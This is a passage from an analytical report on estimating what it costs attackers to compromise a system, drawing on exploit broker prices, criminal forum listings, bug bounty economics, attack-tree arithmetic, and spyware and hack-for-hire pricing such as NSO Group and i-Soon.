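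Williams was also in a weak position to bargain. He was selling stolen property to the broker under the name "John Taylor", so he could not openly invite rival bids. He could not honestly sell exclusive rights either, because his employer had developed the components for its own customers. He also signed his first contract, for about $240,000, in 2022, before Operation Zero advertised $20 million.

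Payment under the contracts depended on performance. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Operation Zero agreed to pay more after confirming that the first exploit worked, and more still if Williams updated it. The Justice Department likewise describes periodic payments for follow-on support. The $1.3 million therefore includes some payment for maintenance, and part of the unpaid $2.7 million may have been for support that Williams never provided.

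Trenchant estimated its losses at $35 million, and Williams admitted to causing them, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). That is about $4.4 million per component, 27 times what he received for each. The estimate may include more than the market value of the code, such as lost contracts, and a theft victim has no reason to keep the figure low. But Trenchant's customers were paying in large part for secrecy, which was lost when Williams sold the code. Some of that code turned up with a broker in South Korea, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*.

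None of these figures is a price that an attacker paid. Operation Zero bought from Williams to resell, and nobody has published what its customers paid. A planner using the $162,500 average would conclude that an OC3 attacker, whose ceiling is $1 million, could afford six such exploits, while one using the $20 million maximum would conclude that even an OC4 attacker could not afford one. Both conclusions also assume that the attacker could find a seller. Operation Zero has advertised that it sells only to customers in non-NATO countries, and the US Treasury, as quoted in Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026), said that the company had sought to sell to foreign intelligence agencies. A criminal group with $1 million might therefore be unable to buy from it.

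### Listings on criminal forums

Criminals have their own market for exploits, on forums where sellers are anonymous and anyone with access can browse. In May 2016, Krebs on Security described a listing with an asking price of $90,000 for an exploit that supposedly worked on every version of Windows. Kaspersky's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* (2024) counted 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits for remote code execution cost $100,000 on average. Kaspersky warned that the market is full of scams and that it is hard to confirm whether the exploits work.

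*10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, describes ten listings collected in May 2026. One offered an exploit for the core of WordPress, the software behind roughly 43% of websites, for $105,000. The seller said it worked on default installations without a password or any action by the site's owner. If a million sites ran the affected versions, a buyer would pay about ten cents a site, and earning even a dollar from each would bring in almost ten times the price. The price is therefore suspiciously low for what the seller promised. The exploit may be fake or less reliable than advertised, or the seller may have planned to sell it many times.

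Other listings in the same batch give more reason for doubt. One seller asked $200,000 for a "zero-day" in Microsoft's Exchange email server but cited vulnerabilities that Microsoft had patched in 2021. Another asked $90,000 for an exploit that worked only on versions of the Moodle teaching platform that were several years old. An exploit said to take over a computer as soon as Outlook received an email was listed at $100,000, less than the $180,000 asked for a tool that hides a program in a Word document. If both worked as advertised, the Outlook exploit would be far more powerful, because the victim wouldn't have to open anything.

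At the cheaper end of the market, prices fall as exploits age. Trend Micro's *Trends and Shifts in the Underground N-Day Exploit Market* found that the price often depends on how long an exploit has been out and whether a patch exists. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) records an exploit for an unnamed product at $11,000. The seller estimated that about 1,000 systems were affected, which comes to $11 a system, about a hundred times the hypothetical ten cents for WordPress. Forum sellers sometimes don't name the product, so a buyer can't be sure which products are being compared.

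The largest recent survey is *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026), in which the Russian security company BI.ZONE studied forum advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15%. Nearly all the WordPress offers concerned plug-ins, and only one seller mentioned a flaw in the core, quite possibly the one asking $105,000. Some deals closed in under six hours, whereas sales on the legal market in 2007 typically took one or two months, according to a broker Miller interviewed.

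The quick deals show that some buyers trust some sellers, but not what the buyers paid. BI.ZONE's researchers offered no independent confirmation that the exploits worked, and only a quarter of the sellers said that theirs worked on current versions of the software. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reported the study's finding that 77% of the flaws on offer never received a public description. Some of these may be real flaws that the software's makers still don't know about, which would make them valuable. Others may never have existed, and the advertisements look the same in both cases.

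### Grading the prices

The table orders the evidence from strongest to weakest as proof that somebody paid the amount.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court case | Williams' eight components, 2022–2025 (U.S. Department of Justice) | $1.3 million | Payment from a broker to a thief |
| Leaked emails | Flash exploits, 2013–2014 (Tsyrklevich) | $45,000 and $40,000 | Payments for non-exclusive use |
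| Seller's own account | Linux exploit, 2006 (Miller) | $50,000 | Payment from a US agency, before the broker's 10% |
| Press report | FBI's iPhone unlock, 2016 | $900,000 | Reported payment by an end user |
| Negotiation with no known sale | VBI's Windows exploit, 2013 (Tsyrklevich) | $95,000 | Price that both sides had provisionally accepted |
| Broker's advertisement | Operation Zero's phone exploits, 2023 | $20 million | The most that a broker said it would pay |
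| Forum listing | WordPress core exploit, 2026 (Positive Technologies) | $105,000 | An anonymous seller's asking price |

The order concerns only whether money changed hands. The Williams payment is the best documented, but it is a poor guide to what attackers pay because Williams was selling stolen code to a middleman. The leaked emails are a better guide because Hacking Team was a buyer that intended to use the exploits, but its prices are more than a decade old and mostly for software that few people still run.

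### What a price bounds

An attacker can buy an exploit or develop one. Let P be the market price and C the attacker's own expected cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. An attacker who can reach a seller needs to spend only the smaller of P and C, while one who can't has to spend C.

An exploit's price, P, is roughly the same for everyone with access, apart from bargaining and exclusivity, but the cost of developing it, C, varies enormously. Hacking Team hired an Italian researcher, Rosario Valotta, to look for browser flaws, and one of the Firefox crashes he found looked exploitable. The company tried for months to exploit it, without success. VUPEN later used the same flaw to win Pwn2Own, a public hacking contest. C for that flaw was apparently beyond Hacking Team's means but not VUPEN's.

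The emails also show that a buyer could pay less than brokers charged by going directly to a developer. Hacking Team suspected that brokers bought most of their exploits and passed on the higher cost. In 2014 it signed a one-year consulting contract with Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000. The following April, Ching delivered a Windows exploit that could break out of browser sandboxes, and Hacking Team paid him a bonus of about $20,000. VBI had opened at $150,000 for a similar kind of exploit, and COSEINC, a Singaporean dealer, had asked about $360,000 for one that could escape Internet Explorer's sandbox. These were different exploits of different quality, and Ching had a working prototype before the contract began, so the $80,000 leaves out some of the cost. Still, a planner who relied on the brokers' prices would have greatly overestimated the minimum cost of such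 a capability.

Price is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Miller listed twelve factors that set an exploit's value. Most concern its usefulness, such as how many people run the program, whether it is on by default and whether firewalls block it. Only one concerns how hard the flaw is to find, and Miller included it as an indication of how long the flaw would stay secret. A flaw in a program that nobody uses is worth nothing, however hard it is to find. A flaw that took one evening to find can fetch $50,000 or more if it affects enough computers, as Miller's own did.

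Competition normally pushes a price down towards the cheapest producer's cost, but only if sellers can see each other's prices and buyers can compare the goods. Sellers and buyers in the exploit trade can rarely do this. Hacking Team came close to such a comparison when it passed over Netragard's $105,000 Flash exploit for one from Toropov that cost less than half as much and also worked on Apple computers. Few buyers have left such a record, and pricing may work differently now that AI tools are widespread.

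An offer from a reliable seller can still disprove the claim that a system withstands a given budget, at least for attackers who can deal with that seller. A high price can't confirm the claim, because even when the cheapest known offer is $2 million, an attacker with $1 million may still get in by finding the flaw, hiring somebody who can, or using a cheaper route that no broker lists.

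## What does a bug bounty reveal about the cost of finding a flaw?

Brokers' prices can't rule out a cheaper attack, but Schechter thought a software maker could rule one out by offering to buy flaws in its own product. The maker would promise a fixed reward for every new flaw, fix each one reported, and keep the offer open until the reports stopped. It could then claim that breaking its product would cost at least as much as the reward, since anyone able to find a flaw for less would have taken the money. The idea had a precedent in cryptography, where the company RSA had offered up to $200,000 for breaking its keys.

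Many companies now run bug bounties. A large reward that nobody has claimed can be evidence that a product is secure, but the strength of that evidence depends on who was looking for flaws and how likely they were to collect the money.

### A reward that rises until somebody claims it

A company that offers a fixed reward overpays for any flaw that somebody would have reported for less. *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002) proposed starting low and raising the reward until somebody claims it. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) treated this scheme as an auction and gave an example in which a company offers $100 for a flaw and raises the reward by $1 an hour. (The text says $1 a day, but its sums use the hourly rate.) Each time a tester reports a new flaw, the reward drops back to $100. After two weeks without a report, it reaches $436, which the company can cite as a sign that flaws have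 become expensive to find.

A tester who has found a flaw can wait for the reward to grow, but only the first person to report it gets paid. Suppose a flaw costs Alice $300 to find and would cost the next-cheapest tester $500. Alice can profitably report it once the reward passes $300, and beyond $500 she risks the other tester reporting it first. The company therefore pays between $300 and $500. As testers find the easy flaws, the reward rises, and so does the estimate of what it costs to break the product.

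Schechter also suggested offering a reward for a flaw in a competitor's product. If somebody sells a working exploit for $100, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the competitor's product costs no more than $100 to break. A completed sale is better evidence than an unclaimed reward because it doesn't depend on how many people were looking. But the $100 limit applies only until the competitor fixes the flaw, and the seller might have refused to sell to a criminal at that price.

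### What an unclaimed reward shows

Let c be what a searcher expects to spend for each flaw found, including the cost of searches that find nothing. Let q be the chance that a searcher who has found a flaw then receives the reward, R. Searching is worthwhile only if

qR > c.

If capable people were free to search and nobody claimed the reward R, the cost c of finding the flaw is probably at least qR, which can be far less than R. If a $2 million reward goes unclaimed and q = 0.1, we can conclude only that finding the flaw probably costs at least $200,000.

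An attacker doesn't face the same discount, because they have to find the flaw but don't have to report it first or satisfy a reviewer. If the search costs $250,000, no bounty hunter in this example would undertake it, but a group with RAND's OC3 budget of $1 million could easily afford it. The unclaimed $2 million would rule out that group only if q were at least 0.5.

Ozment acknowledged in a footnote that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because testers also face risk and the cost of reporting, but considered the approximation good enough. Ozment also assumed that testers care only about their average earnings. Freelancers may be more cautious. With q = 0.1, a search costing $150,000 earns an average profit of $50,000, but nine finders in ten lose $150,000. If that risk deters everyone, the reward stays unclaimed even though c is below $200,000.

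An unclaimed bounty may not show that a flaw is hard to find if a rival buyer offers more. Suppose a broker will reliably pay $1 million for a flaw whose bounty is worth only $200,000 on average. A finder who cares only about money will sell to the broker, so the bounty will remain unclaimed even if the flaw took a weekend to find.

### Why cheap flaws can go unreported

The number of capable people looking may be small. Ozment pointed out that testers must learn a product before they can find flaws in it, which discourages newcomers. In *Hacking for good*, a study of the bounty platform HackerOne, Sridhar and Ng (2021) cite a figure that the top 7% of hackers submit nearly 40% of valid reports. A reward may therefore go unclaimed because a few experts are busy elsewhere. Google seems to have had this doubt about libjpeg, a widely used image-processing library. In a post on the Chromium Blog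 (2012), it announced bonuses that covered serious flaws in libjpeg, noted that there had been none for well over a decade, and asked whether anyone could find one.

Duplicate reports also lower q. If ten hunters independently find the same flaw and each is equally likely to report it first, each has a one in ten chance of payment. One of them is still paid, so duplicates matter mainly because they discourage people from starting. Duplicates also give information about how hard a flaw is to find, and *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) estimated this difficulty from the probability that somebody else would rediscover a flaw in Chromium or Firefox. According to the Chromium Blog, Google tried to reduce hunters' risk of duplication in 2014 by letting them report a flaw first and send a working exploit later.

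Payouts usually fall well below the advertised maximum. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, or roughly $1,160 each, on a scale that ran from $500 to $10,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. Most flaws would never have qualified for the maximum, so the average doesn't show how much a hunter could expect for an excellent one.

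The same study shows how misleading a price comparison between products can be. Finifter and colleagues found that Firefox had far more critical flaws than Chrome, which they attributed to a difference in how the two browsers were built. Yet by price per flaw, Firefox would look more than two and a half times as hard to break, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, paid a flat $3,000 for each of 190 flaws, about $570,000 in total. Mozilla chose that price, and a flat price doesn't show how much less some hunters would have accepted.

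Some people cannot claim a reward. In the last figures HackerOne published before Sridhar and Ng's study, 79% of its programmes were open only to invited hackers. A Pentagon programme admitted only people based in the United States. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading hackers, nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared a lawsuit. Their silence did not make those flaws more expensive for attackers to find. Schechter's scheme would have let people report anonymously, so that even somebody who had bought a flaw on the black market could resell it to the maker.

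It is harder to observe whether hackers get better offers elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, suggested that hackers may be less likely to report flaws that criminals can easily profit from. Sridhar and Ng found that the median programme received four valid reports a month. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer than comparable companies in other sectors, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. These estimates are uncertain, and banks may have fewer flaws to report.

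### How hunters respond to higher rewards

Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020 to estimate the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which reports rise when rewards rise by 1%. Simple comparisons can mislead because a burst of reports can itself slow a company's responses or attract other companies to the platform. Sridhar and Ng therefore used past response times and the number of recent public data breaches as stand-ins, since a burst of reports was unlikely to influence either.

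They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, so a programme that received four valid reports a month could double its rewards and gain less than one extra report a month. The hackers were evidently working partly for experience, reputation or other non-financial reasons. Finifter and colleagues had similarly found that browser bug hunters typically earned less than a full-time salary and most often received only one reward. An attacker who has to hire staff can't count on such cheap labour, so the bounty paid for a flaw can understate what the same flaw would cost the attacker.

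The study had no measure of how serious each flaw was, which probably made the elasticity look too low. HackerOne's programme managers told the researchers that newcomers were the least sensitive to price, while the best hackers, who had other opportunities, responded more. Reports fell as programmes aged. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th. This decline is consistent with the remaining flaws becoming harder to find, although hackers may also have moved on to newer targets.

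Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) could separate serious flaws from minor ones in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. In July 2024 Google more than tripled the top reward in its main bounty programme, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the lowest tier unchanged. Rewards had barely moved since 2013. The researchers, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 flaws reported by 487 people. They used two other Google programmes with unchanged reward scales as a comparison.

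| Type of flaw | Reports per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.2 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.3 |
| Top tier of targets | about 0.3 → 3.3 | Not given here | 7.2 |

The overall elasticity matches the upper end of Sridhar and Ng's range. Reports on the most sensitive targets, however, rose about tenfold, from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, as calculated from the shares of reports given in the study. Few of these reports arrived before the change, so the elasticity estimate of 7.2 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4). The number of reports to the comparison programmes did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues knew of no major change in competing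 rewards during the period, but they could not check every outside offer.

Google received few top-tier reports before it raised its rewards in July 2024, partly because of what skilled people could earn by doing something else. The small number therefore did not by itself show that such flaws were nearly exhausted or extremely expensive to find. Much of the later increase came from people who had already been hunting for flaws in Google's products, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of them may always have been able to find the more valuable ones. The higher rewards also attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, without increasing the total number of new participants.

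Wang and colleagues ended their main study in 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI tools. In 2025 these tools produced so many worthless reports that they overloaded some reviewers, which could make payment slower and less certain for everyone else.

### Apple's $2 million reward

Apple (2025) announced a new reward scale, effective November 2025, that pays much more for iPhone exploits that might result from month-long, multi-stage research. A "zero-click" attack requires no action by the phone's owner, and a "one-click" attack requires one, such as opening a link.

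| Attack | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click chain from a distance | $1 million | $2 million |
| One-click chain from a distance | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Attack on a locked phone in the attacker's hands | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Escape from an app's sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 |

Bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional set of stricter protections, or for finding flaws in test versions can raise the top reward above $5 million. Apple explained that new defences had made working exploits harder and slower to develop. It also said that the only system-level attacks it saw against iPhones in practice came from mercenary spyware, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars to develop. Apple said it wanted researchers to study comparable attacks.

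Rewards depend on what a company wants people to study as well as on how hard the work is, so changes in Apple's reward scale can't be read as changes in the cost of finding a flaw. Apple quadrupled its reward for a wireless attack while doubling its top reward, even though it had never observed a real zero-click attack carried out purely over nearby wireless.

Apple had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. The largest individual awards it mentioned were $500,000, a quarter of the new headline figure. Apple offers up to $2 million for a zero-click network attack that reaches the kernel, the core of the operating system, but only $350,000 for one that stops short of it. The top rewards apply only to the latest hardware and software, so an unclaimed reward is weak evidence of what it costs to attack an older phone.

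The announcement also made payment more likely. Apple built "target flags" into its systems, which a researcher can capture to prove that an exploit has reached a particular level of control. The flag determines the size of the award, and Apple can approve the award before the fix is ready. Researchers are therefore less uncertain about what the reviewer will decide, so an unclaimed reward with flags is somewhat better evidence of cost than one without them.

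In two cases Apple did roughly what Schechter had recommended, offering rewards for attacks that nobody had ever shown it. It offered $100,000 for a complete bypass, without any action by the user, of Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that checks downloaded programs. It offered $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud. If both rewards remain unclaimed, a planner can raise the lower limit on each cost somewhat, subject to the same doubts about who was looking.

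Ozment's version of the scheme sets a much stricter test of whether a product is secure enough. Customers can safely rely on the product only if the information it protects, added up across all customers, is worth no more than the unclaimed reward. Apple has more than 2.35 billion active devices, so a $2 million reward comes to less than a tenth of a cent per device. Ozment accepted that widely used products would nearly always fail this test, and thought the reward was more useful for comparing products.

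### Contest prizes and broker offers

Pwn2Own, the contest in which VUPEN used the Firefox flaw that had defeated Hacking Team, provides another set of public prices. The organisers announce a prize for each target in advance, and contestants have to break into it in front of judges. Many targets return each year, so their prizes can be compared over time. A successful entry proves that somebody could build the exploit, but the exploit may have cost more than the prize, since a winner such as VUPEN also gains publicity with potential customers. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than an unclaimed open bounty, because contestants need a working exploit on a particular day and a patch released the week before can leave them without one.

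Brokers advertise much more than Apple for the same class of target. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) lists Crowdfense's 2024 offers as $7 million for a full iPhone chain and $9 million for a zero-click attack through text messages. Apple offered $1 million at the time and offers $2 million now. Ellis argues that brokers and bounty programmes often pay for different things, since most bounty programmes buy only knowledge of a flaw. Apple's top reward requires a complete working chain, which is closer to what Crowdfense buys, but the researcher doesn't have to maintain the exploit after reporting it.

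A finder choosing between buyers would also have to weigh the chance of being paid. If Apple has a 90% chance of paying its full $2 million, Crowdfense's $7 million offer is worth more only if the finder expects to receive more than about 26% of it. Brokers pay in stages, and Williams received a small fraction of what Operation Zero advertised, so a cautious finder could reasonably choose Apple. Many would also prefer a legal, public award to a secret sale that gives them no control over how the exploit is used.

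Apple's reward can raise the price an attacker has to pay, because a researcher who is confident of collecting $2 million has little financial reason to sell the same exploit chain to a broker for $1 million. Attackers avoid this extra cost if they develop exploits in-house or buy from people Apple will not or cannot pay.

Ozment warned that a tester could sell a flaw twice, first by reporting it for the reward and then by selling it to attackers to use until the patch arrived. The proposed remedy was to withhold part of the reward if attackers exploited the flaw before the patch. That penalty would be harder to apply to Apple's faster awards, which researchers may receive before a fix exists.

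## What does a complete attack cost, and why does it cost some attackers less?

A bounty or a broker's offer prices a single flaw, but an attacker has to pay for the whole attack, including staff, servers and steps that don't involve a software flaw. This total is the system's cost to compromise, and planners usually estimate it by breaking the attack into steps.

### Adding up an attack tree

Schneier (1999) wrote in *Attack Trees* that "security" has no meaning without answers to questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" The article described a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. Schneier had already proposed, in a 1996 patent application, giving each step a cost, time or probability and calculating a figure for the whole attack. The idea resembles the fault trees that safety engineers use to work out how a machine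 might fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, traces the first security diagrams of this kind to Weiss in 1991 and counts more than 30 approaches since.

If an attacker needs all of several steps, the attack costs the sum of what each step costs, but if any one step is enough, the attacker takes the cheapest. Suppose an attacker wants to copy a company's customer database and has three ways to do it. The figures in this example are invented.

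| Route | Steps and costs | Total | Chance of success | Total divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | Buy an exploit for the remote-access gateway ($150,000), then find and copy the database ($50,000) | $200,000 | 80% | $250,000 |
| Stolen password | Trick an employee into revealing a password ($10,000), then find and copy the database ($50,000) | $60,000 | 30% | $200,000 |
| Bribe | Find and pay an administrator who can already copy the database ($80,000) | $80,000 | 50% | $160,000 |

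By these totals, the attack costs $60,000, less than half the price of the exploit alone. If the company hardened its gateway until the exploit cost $300,000, the attack would still cost $60,000. A planner who looked only at brokers' prices would miss this, because those prices don't cover passwords or bribes.

RAND lists both among its 38 attack methods, along with extortion and the theft of less secure copies of the same data. Some of the methods are very cheap, and RAND's examples include a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

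An attack tree contains only the routes that the planner thought of. RAND assumes that capable attackers have methods unknown to security experts, and the national security officials it interviewed said that the public never learns of most attacks by well-resourced states. Adding a missing route can only lower the calculated cost or leave it unchanged, so if the costs of the individual steps are right, the calculated cost is an upper limit, as Wiener's estimate for DES was.

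The cost of each step also depends on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a guide to attack trees, assumes in its own example that the attacker hires people for each task, and warns that the figures could be very different for a skilled attacker, whose time might be a better measure. In the database example, a skilled intruder working alone might count the $50,000 step as a few weeks of evening work.

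### Dividing by the chance of success

The cheapest attempt may not be the cheapest way to succeed. An attempt that costs c and works with probability p must be made 1/p times on average to succeed once, so the expected cost of one success is c/p. In the example, this makes the bribe the cheapest route, at $160,000, compared with $200,000 for the password.

This division assumes the attacker pays for every step of every attempt. But an attacker who fails to get a password won't pay for the search for the database. Suppose the password trick works 40% of the time and the search 75% of the time, which together give the 30% in the table. An average attempt then costs $10,000 plus 40% of $50,000, or $30,000. Dividing by 30% gives $100,000 per success, half the earlier figure, which makes the password the cheapest route again. Attackers can save a lot by putting the cheap, uncertain step first.

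The zero-day figure is also too high. An attacker whose first attempt fails still owns the exploit and has to repeat only the $50,000 search, if nobody has noticed the intrusion. The expected cost is therefore $150,000 plus $62,500, or $212,500, instead of $250,000.

However, repeated attempts are rarely independent. An administrator who refuses a bribe may report it, and the company will then watch its other administrators more closely. The attacker may therefore get only one try, in which case the expected cost per success means little and what matters is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the example, $80,000 buys a 50% chance of copying the database. A company that calculated a cost of $100,000 or $160,000 and announced that it was "secure against $80,000" would be wrong about half the time.

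### Spreading the cost over many targets

The exploit in the last example is a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once, while the search for the database is a marginal cost, which the attacker pays again for each target. If building or buying a capability costs F, and using it on one more target costs m, then an attacker with n targets pays

F/n + m

for each. With F at $150,000 and m at $50,000, one target costs $200,000 and ten targets cost $65,000 each.

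RAND warned in 2024 that planners often leave out the distinction between an attack's end-to-end cost and the cost of one more attack. People commonly judge an attack's feasibility by estimating its cost, for instance $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for remote code execution in the Chrome browser. But states with significant infrastructure routinely develop such tools and use them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than the end-to-end figure.

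A rough calculation puts US spy agencies' spending on purchased exploits at about $109,000 per operation, well under the $1 million that RAND allows a criminal syndicate. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* takes a figure of $25.1 million for the NSA's purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013 from a leaked US intelligence budget. The calculation divides that by the 231 cyber operations that US spy agencies carried out in 2011, according to the press report that RAND cites. The two years don't match, and the budget line leaves out flaws that the NSA found itself, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

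Even a state can't increase n indefinitely, because each use of a secret exploit might reveal it. In Schechter and Smith's model it lasts for 1/d uses on average, where d is the chance of exposure at each use. Replacing n with 1/d gives a long-run cost per target of

F × d + m.

If the $500,000 exploit has a 2% chance of exposure each time it is used, the attacker should count $10,000 per target towards replacing it. If the chance is 20%, the attacker should count $100,000. This holds even for an attacker who paid for the exploit years ago, since using it again risks exposing it. An attacker with a valuable zero-day therefore has a reason to save it for important targets, and a defender who gets better at detecting attacks makes every later attack more expensive.

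### NSO Group's price list

A price list from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone spyware to governments, shows how fast the average cost per target can fall as a customer adds targets. The New York Times described one of the company's commercial proposals in a 2016 report, which NWAonline reprinted. A customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or ten Android phones. Extra targets came in packages, and the table adds each package separately to the first ten phones.

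| Purchase | Price of the extra package | Price per extra phone | Total spent | Average per phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and 10 phones | None | None | $1,150,000 | $115,000 |
| 10 more | $150,000 | $15,000 | $1,300,000 | $65,000 |
| 20 more | $250,000 | $12,500 | $1,400,000 | $46,700 |
| 50 more | $500,000 | $10,000 | $1,650,000 | $27,500 |
| 100 more | $800,000 | $8,000 | $1,950,000 | $17,700 |

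The same spyware thus cost $115,000 or $17,700 a phone, depending on how many people the customer wanted to watch. NSO also charged 17% of the total price for maintenance each year after the first. For the largest purchase, maintenance would cost $331,500 a year and raise the average cost per phone to about $29,800 over five years of use.

Planners can easily misread both averages. A police force with $115,000 could not have used NSO's product to spy on one phone, because installation alone cost more than four times that. RAND's OC3 ceiling of $1 million is also less than the price of the smallest package. The averages matter to a customer who has already paid the fixed cost, for whom the next phone cost between $8,000 and $15,000.

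NSO charged $500,000 to break into five BlackBerrys, or $100,000 each, compared with $65,000 for an iPhone. (The compilation of exploit prices lists ten BlackBerrys for the same sum, but the Times' figure is closer to the source.) BlackBerrys may have been harder to break into. NSO may also have had fewer customers who wanted to attack them, and so fewer to share the cost of developing the attack.

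Rivals used different pricing formulas. The compilation lists Intellexa's Predator spyware at about €9,000 per successful infection, close to NSO's price for an extra phone. It also lists an offer of unlimited infections for €16 million, with at most ten phones under observation at a time. Under that contract, the customer would pay no fee for another infection, so its budget would no longer determine how many people it could spy on over a year.

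These customer prices don't show what an attack cost the sellers. NSO had fixed costs to recover and could charge whatever governments would pay. According to the compilation, NSO sold its Pegasus spyware for $5.5 million to a reseller, which sold it to Ghana's telecommunications regulator for $8 million, about 45% more.

### Buying one mailbox at a time

Some attackers sell results instead of tools. In March 2025, as Axios reported, US prosecutors announced charges against employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's intelligence and police ministries. According to the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon charged the ministries the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more to analyse the contents.

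Because customers paid i-Soon for success, its prices had to cover its failures. In October 2017 its employees sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, hoping staff would type their passwords into a fake sign-in page, but got nothing. If i-Soon charged $40,000 for an inbox and succeeded in one job out of four, it would lose money if it spent more than $10,000 on the average job. Its prices are therefore closer to c/p than to the cost of one attempt.

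i-Soon's prices also include a share of its fixed costs. At times the company had more than 100 employees, and it worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, some of which operated independently of each other. A provincial police bureau that wanted three mailboxes could buy them for perhaps $100,000 without hiring any hackers. Building the same team for only three mailboxes would have cost the bureau far more per mailbox.

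The price of an inbox could be very different from the cost of breaking into it. Prosecutors allege that between 2022 and 2023, i-Soon employees broke into an email server belonging to a large American religious organisation and gained access to about 200 inboxes. At its usual rates, i-Soon would charge between $2 million and $15 million for that many. Once the employees had reached the first inbox, the others on the same server probably cost very little to reach. i-Soon tried to sell the access, and at least one agency showed interest.

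i-Soon's prices are evidence that a Chinese government agency with $75,000 could often get into an ordinary mailbox. They don't indicate what a well-defended mailbox would cost, because i-Soon did not have to accept difficult jobs and a price per success doesn't account for the requests it turned down or never fulfilled.

### Measuring the effort directly

A company can measure how hard it is to attack, without relying on estimates or prices, by paying a group called a red team to attack it. The effort the team needs to reach its goal is one way to measure the system's work factor, the cryptographers' term for the work an attacker has to do. *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008), a set of training slides from Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, says that attack-based metrics describe the "capabilities and commitment" an attack requires. Both are necessary, because a team without the skill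 may never succeed, however long it tries.

Other researchers have tried to calculate the time to compromise from a model of the system. In 2009 the threat-modelling project Trike proposed treating a system like a network of electrical resistors, where the time an attacker needs to move from one level of access to the next corresponds to resistance. The equations for electrical circuits then give the total time. Designers would estimate the time for each step first and measure it once the system was in use.

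In such a network, steps in sequence add up, as they do in an attack tree. But two alternative routes that take ten hours each have a combined resistance of five hours, while an attack tree would give ten. Both figures can be right. If the time for each route is random and the chance of success in the next hour never changes, two teams trying both routes at once will take five hours on average. Together they will have worked ten hours, so the attack is twice as fast for the same wages. An attacker who can spend more at once can therefore finish sooner, as with Wiener's DES machine.

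Few published studies compare the predictions of such models with real attacks, partly because a single test provides little information. Suppose a red team breaks into a company after 30 days, and its chance of success was the same every day. The 95% confidence interval for the average time a team like that would need runs from about 8 days to more than three years. If the team gives up after 30 days without success, the company can be 95% confident only that the average is above about 10 days. The company can't get a better estimate by repeating the test twenty times, because the team learns the system on its first visit and the company fixes whatever the team finds.

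Red teams also work under rules that criminals ignore. Companies seldom let their testers bribe or threaten staff, which may be the cheapest routes in the attack tree. But testers have permission, so they don't need to be paid for the risk of prison. A red team's attack can therefore cost more or less than a criminal's, depending on which difference matters more. A red team that succeeds with $60,000 has shown that the system isn't secure against a $60,000 attack, but failure on the same budget is much weaker evidence that the system is secure against one.

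### Unequal power from equal budgets

If a criminal group and an intelligence service each spend $1 million on the same target, the service may have cheaper branches in its attack tree, and some that the criminals lack altogether. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack methods likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

A state can also obtain what an attack needs without buying it. According to the i-Soon indictment, in May 2017 a police officer in Chengdu gave the company the username and password of the administrator account for the website of a New York newspaper that opposed the Chinese Communist Party, so i-Soon got the password without paying for it. RAND warns that organisations will have a much harder time protecting themselves if the intelligence services of the country they are based in use state power against them, since those services may be able to enter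 a building or compel a supplier to help.

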